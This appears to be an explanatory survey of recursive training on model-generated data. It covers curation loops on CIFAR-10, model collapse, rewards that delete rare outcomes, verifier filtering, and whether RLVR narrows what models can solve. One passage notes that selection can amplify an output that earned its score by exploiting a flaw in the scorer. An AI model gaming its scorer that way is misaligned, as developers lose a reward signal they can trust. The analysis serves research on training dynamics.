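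They tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and trained on the 2,500 that the choice rule selected. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the model ended up generating almost only planes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

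The loop remained stable when two thirds of the training data in each round were real photographs. The classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. In the two-type example with a very large choice of images, the same mixture would hold the share of planes at 58%.

Including real data in each round limits how far an image's probability can fall or rise. Let c be the curated share of the training data. Each round gives every image at least 1 − c times its original probability, so no image disappears. If each choice is among K images, curation multiplies an image's current probability by at most K. When cK is below 1, the image's probability therefore never exceeds (1 − c)/(1 − cK) times the original. With four images per choice and one sixth of the data curated, that limit is 2.5 for any number of rounds. Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence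 is the logarithm of this limit. Their experiment used a larger curated share and kept one image in 20, so the bound probably doesn't guarantee the stability they observed.

Later work relaxes the assumption that users' choices are sincere and fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) allows for some malicious curation, and finds on CIFAR-10 that adding limited real data is not an adequate defence. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let people's tastes adapt to what they see. If the model trains only on curated outputs, the loop ends with a single item that had an early advantage, so a different starting point can lead to a different item. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same mix of items from any starting point.

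### Three kinds of rare output

How common a rare output becomes in this loop depends on its score. The table shows the factor by which best-of-4 with a copying learner multiplies the probability of an output that starts at one in 10,000.

| Score of the rare output | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of all | 4 | 16 | 64 | 970 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 | practically 0 |
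| Median | 0.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Unrelated to score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After five rounds, the output with the highest score makes up nearly 10% of the model's outputs. This is useful if the output is a brilliant solution, but harmful if it got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. An output at the 90th percentile becomes more common for two rounds and then almost disappears, so a developer who checked only those two rounds would wrongly expect it to keep becoming more common.

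The last row covers features that occur equally often at every score, such as an unusual but harmless turn of phrase. These features can disappear by chance, but selection does not change their average frequency, because they become more common in the cases where they survive. If each round keeps 10,000 outputs, a feature with a probability of one in 10,000 is absent from the first round's training data 37% of the time. A learner that copies the observed frequencies will then never produce it again. The chance of loss rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. With 100,000 kept outputs per round, it is 4% after five rounds and 18% after ten.

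*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this process widely known as model collapse. In the paper's simplest model, each generation copies the output frequencies in a finite, unfiltered sample from the previous one. Eventually only one output remains, and each output's chance of being that one equals its original probability. An output that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore has a 99.99% chance of eventually being lost.

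They also ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the test text better. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations used no original text, the paper reports a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means an increase of that size, since a perplexity of 28 would be better than the 34 achieved with real text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the deterioration was minor. In one example without any original text, a prompt about church architecture led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

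The models in this experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so filtered out unusual text. The experiment therefore did not isolate loss by chance. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced, which indicates accumulating errors as well as a loss of variety.

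Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast chance alone causes forgetting in simple distributions and concluded that it takes a long time with many samples. If each generation fits a normal curve to 100 unfiltered draws from the previous one, the SD typically takes about 140 rounds to halve. With 10,000 draws, it takes about 14,000 rounds. Keeping only the top 10% by score reduces the score's SD by more than half in one round, whatever the sample size.

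The risk of collapse also depends on whether engineers discard old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises proofs that the variance must eventually collapse if each generation's outputs replace all earlier data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies that found that accumulating real and synthetic data prevents complete collapse. But a rare kind of output can still become much rarer without disappearing. The paper therefore forecasts the chance that this output's frequency falls below a chosen fraction of the original within a given number of rounds, and allows for later recovery.

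### A training objective that favours deletion

A reward can lead a model to drop rare outputs even when the engineers want to keep them. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied how to train language models to sample from a stated distribution. When asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, a small model gave heads a probability of 68%.

A possible remedy is to draw G samples from the model, compare their frequencies with the target, and reward the model for a small difference. Arabi and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They show that for some targets, a model that never produces outcomes whose target probability is below 1/G earns a higher reward than one that matches the target.

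In their example, G is 64. One common outcome has a probability of 90%, and 64 rare ones share the other 10%, so each has a probability of about 0.16%. A model that always gives the common outcome has a distance of exactly 0.1. A model that samples perfectly has an average distance of 0.1056, and so gets a worse reward. With 64 samples, a rare outcome appears either not at all or at least 1.6% of the time, ten times its target rate. These fluctuations increase the average distance slightly more than leaving out the rare outcomes altogether does.

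Training with this reward left the typical error on most target distributions at about 0.55, where it had started. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each sample separately, by twice the difference between its outcome's target probability and that outcome's frequency among the other samples in the group. This removed 79% of the avoidable error on the same targets. The size of the difference mattered for distributions with many rare outcomes, where the typical error ended at 0.10 with this reward and at 0.60 with a version that used only the sign of the difference.

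The corrected method still has a slight bias against rare outcomes, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. In the example, its ideal solution would lower the probability of each rare outcome from 0.156% to 0.134%. For some other targets it would delete the rarest outcomes, although with groups of 64 their combined probability is at most 1.6%. The coin also remained imperfect after training, landing heads 4.1% of the time. The tendency to delete outcomes comes from scoring a whole group against a target distribution, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning that checks each answer separately.

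### What a verifier can rescue

Feng and colleagues argue that model-generated data become useful if a verifier can separate good examples from bad ones. In their main experiment, they trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5×5 matrices. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, the best was that accurate for 60% of matrices. But the model could not reliably identify the good candidates, and the one it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19%.

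The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers, 50 times the original amount of data. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the one that had generated the data. A perfect verifier, which kept only answers within 1% of the truth, nearly doubled the accuracy.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps an incorrect one. For an idealised task with two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the trained model becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

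p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the error rate is above it. This condition means that the model succeeds when correct examples outnumber incorrect ones after filtering. If 80% of the generated labels are wrong, a verifier that keeps every correct label must reject more than three quarters of the wrong ones.

In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65. The generator's error rate was about 80%, going by the accuracy Feng and colleagues report, although they describe 0.65 as close to it. At that p*, roughly two thirds of the kept answers were still wrong by the 1% standard. Many of these may have been close to correct, and different errors may have partly cancelled out, which cannot happen when there are only two labels. The formula therefore ranks verifiers better than it predicts the point at which they become useful.

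A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In the news experiment, a version of Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was no better than random choice at selecting training data, while selection by Llama-2 helped. Choosing the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked best. These experiments cover one round of training, so they do not show whether an imperfect verifier would still work after several rounds had made the mistakes it tends to accept more common.

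### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can produce

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) closely resembles the filter-and-train loop. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new solutions or only makes it produce existing ones more reliably, with less variety.

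In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

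Such a reversal can happen even if the trained model can still solve every problem the base model could. Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems at a success rate of 20% each, solves another 30 at 2% each, and never solves the last ten. Training raises the rate on the easier problems to 80% but lowers the rate on the harder ones to 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 13% to 48%, while pass@256 falls from 90% to 67%. With many thousands of attempts per problem, both models would reach 90%.

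Filtering by correctness cannot cause this on its own. A learner that kept and copied all correct answers to each problem would solve every problem the base model had any chance of solving. In real training, however, if the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it will fail all eight of its attempts 99% of the time. It then learns from easier problems, and habits that help with those may make it worse at harder ones.

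*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. When the measure also requires correct reasoning, RLVR helps at every k. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, but not all. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered and 23 of the 25 that the trained model had answered. They also found the reversal in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests.

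Other researchers report solutions that the base model did not find. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. If the base model's success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts, so a fair comparison would give the base model fresh attempts too. The paper's stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

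*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Its subtitle summarizes the result as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". The criterion is lenient, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. Finding few such gains is therefore stronger evidence that they are rare. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report from practitioners, describes a test with 30 problems and 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 problems. The trained model solved 19, but none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result. But zero out of ten is compatible with training that makes as many as a quarter of such problems solvable, and the report warns that it tested only one training recipe.

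Types of solution that a model seems to lose during training may only be hard for it to start. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that RLVR changed the model's word choices 11 to 16 times as much before the first arithmetic step as after it. When they supplied the opening of a rarely used type of solution, the trained model's completion rate rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Prompts or training methods that vary the opening might recover some of the lost range of solutions.

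The base model strictly limits RLVR only by ruling out outputs with a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new abilities by improving steps that the model can already perform. If a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, it succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90% raises the overall rate to 59%. Training has only made the existing steps more reliable, but the complete solution will seem new to anyone who compares a few hundred samples from before and after, because the base model would probably not produce it in that many attempts.

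The length and variety of training probably matter as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a prolonged training recipe, kept extending the range of solvable problems on some difficult tasks but plateaued on others. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RLVR mainly sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the base model's ability. This view fits most of the results better than either absolute position. For the standard training runs that Yue and colleagues tested, the evidence suggests that training narrows the range of problems the model can solve at large k. A developer who wants one good answer per problem can accept that, but one who plans to draw hundreds of answers and check them all should also test the base model.
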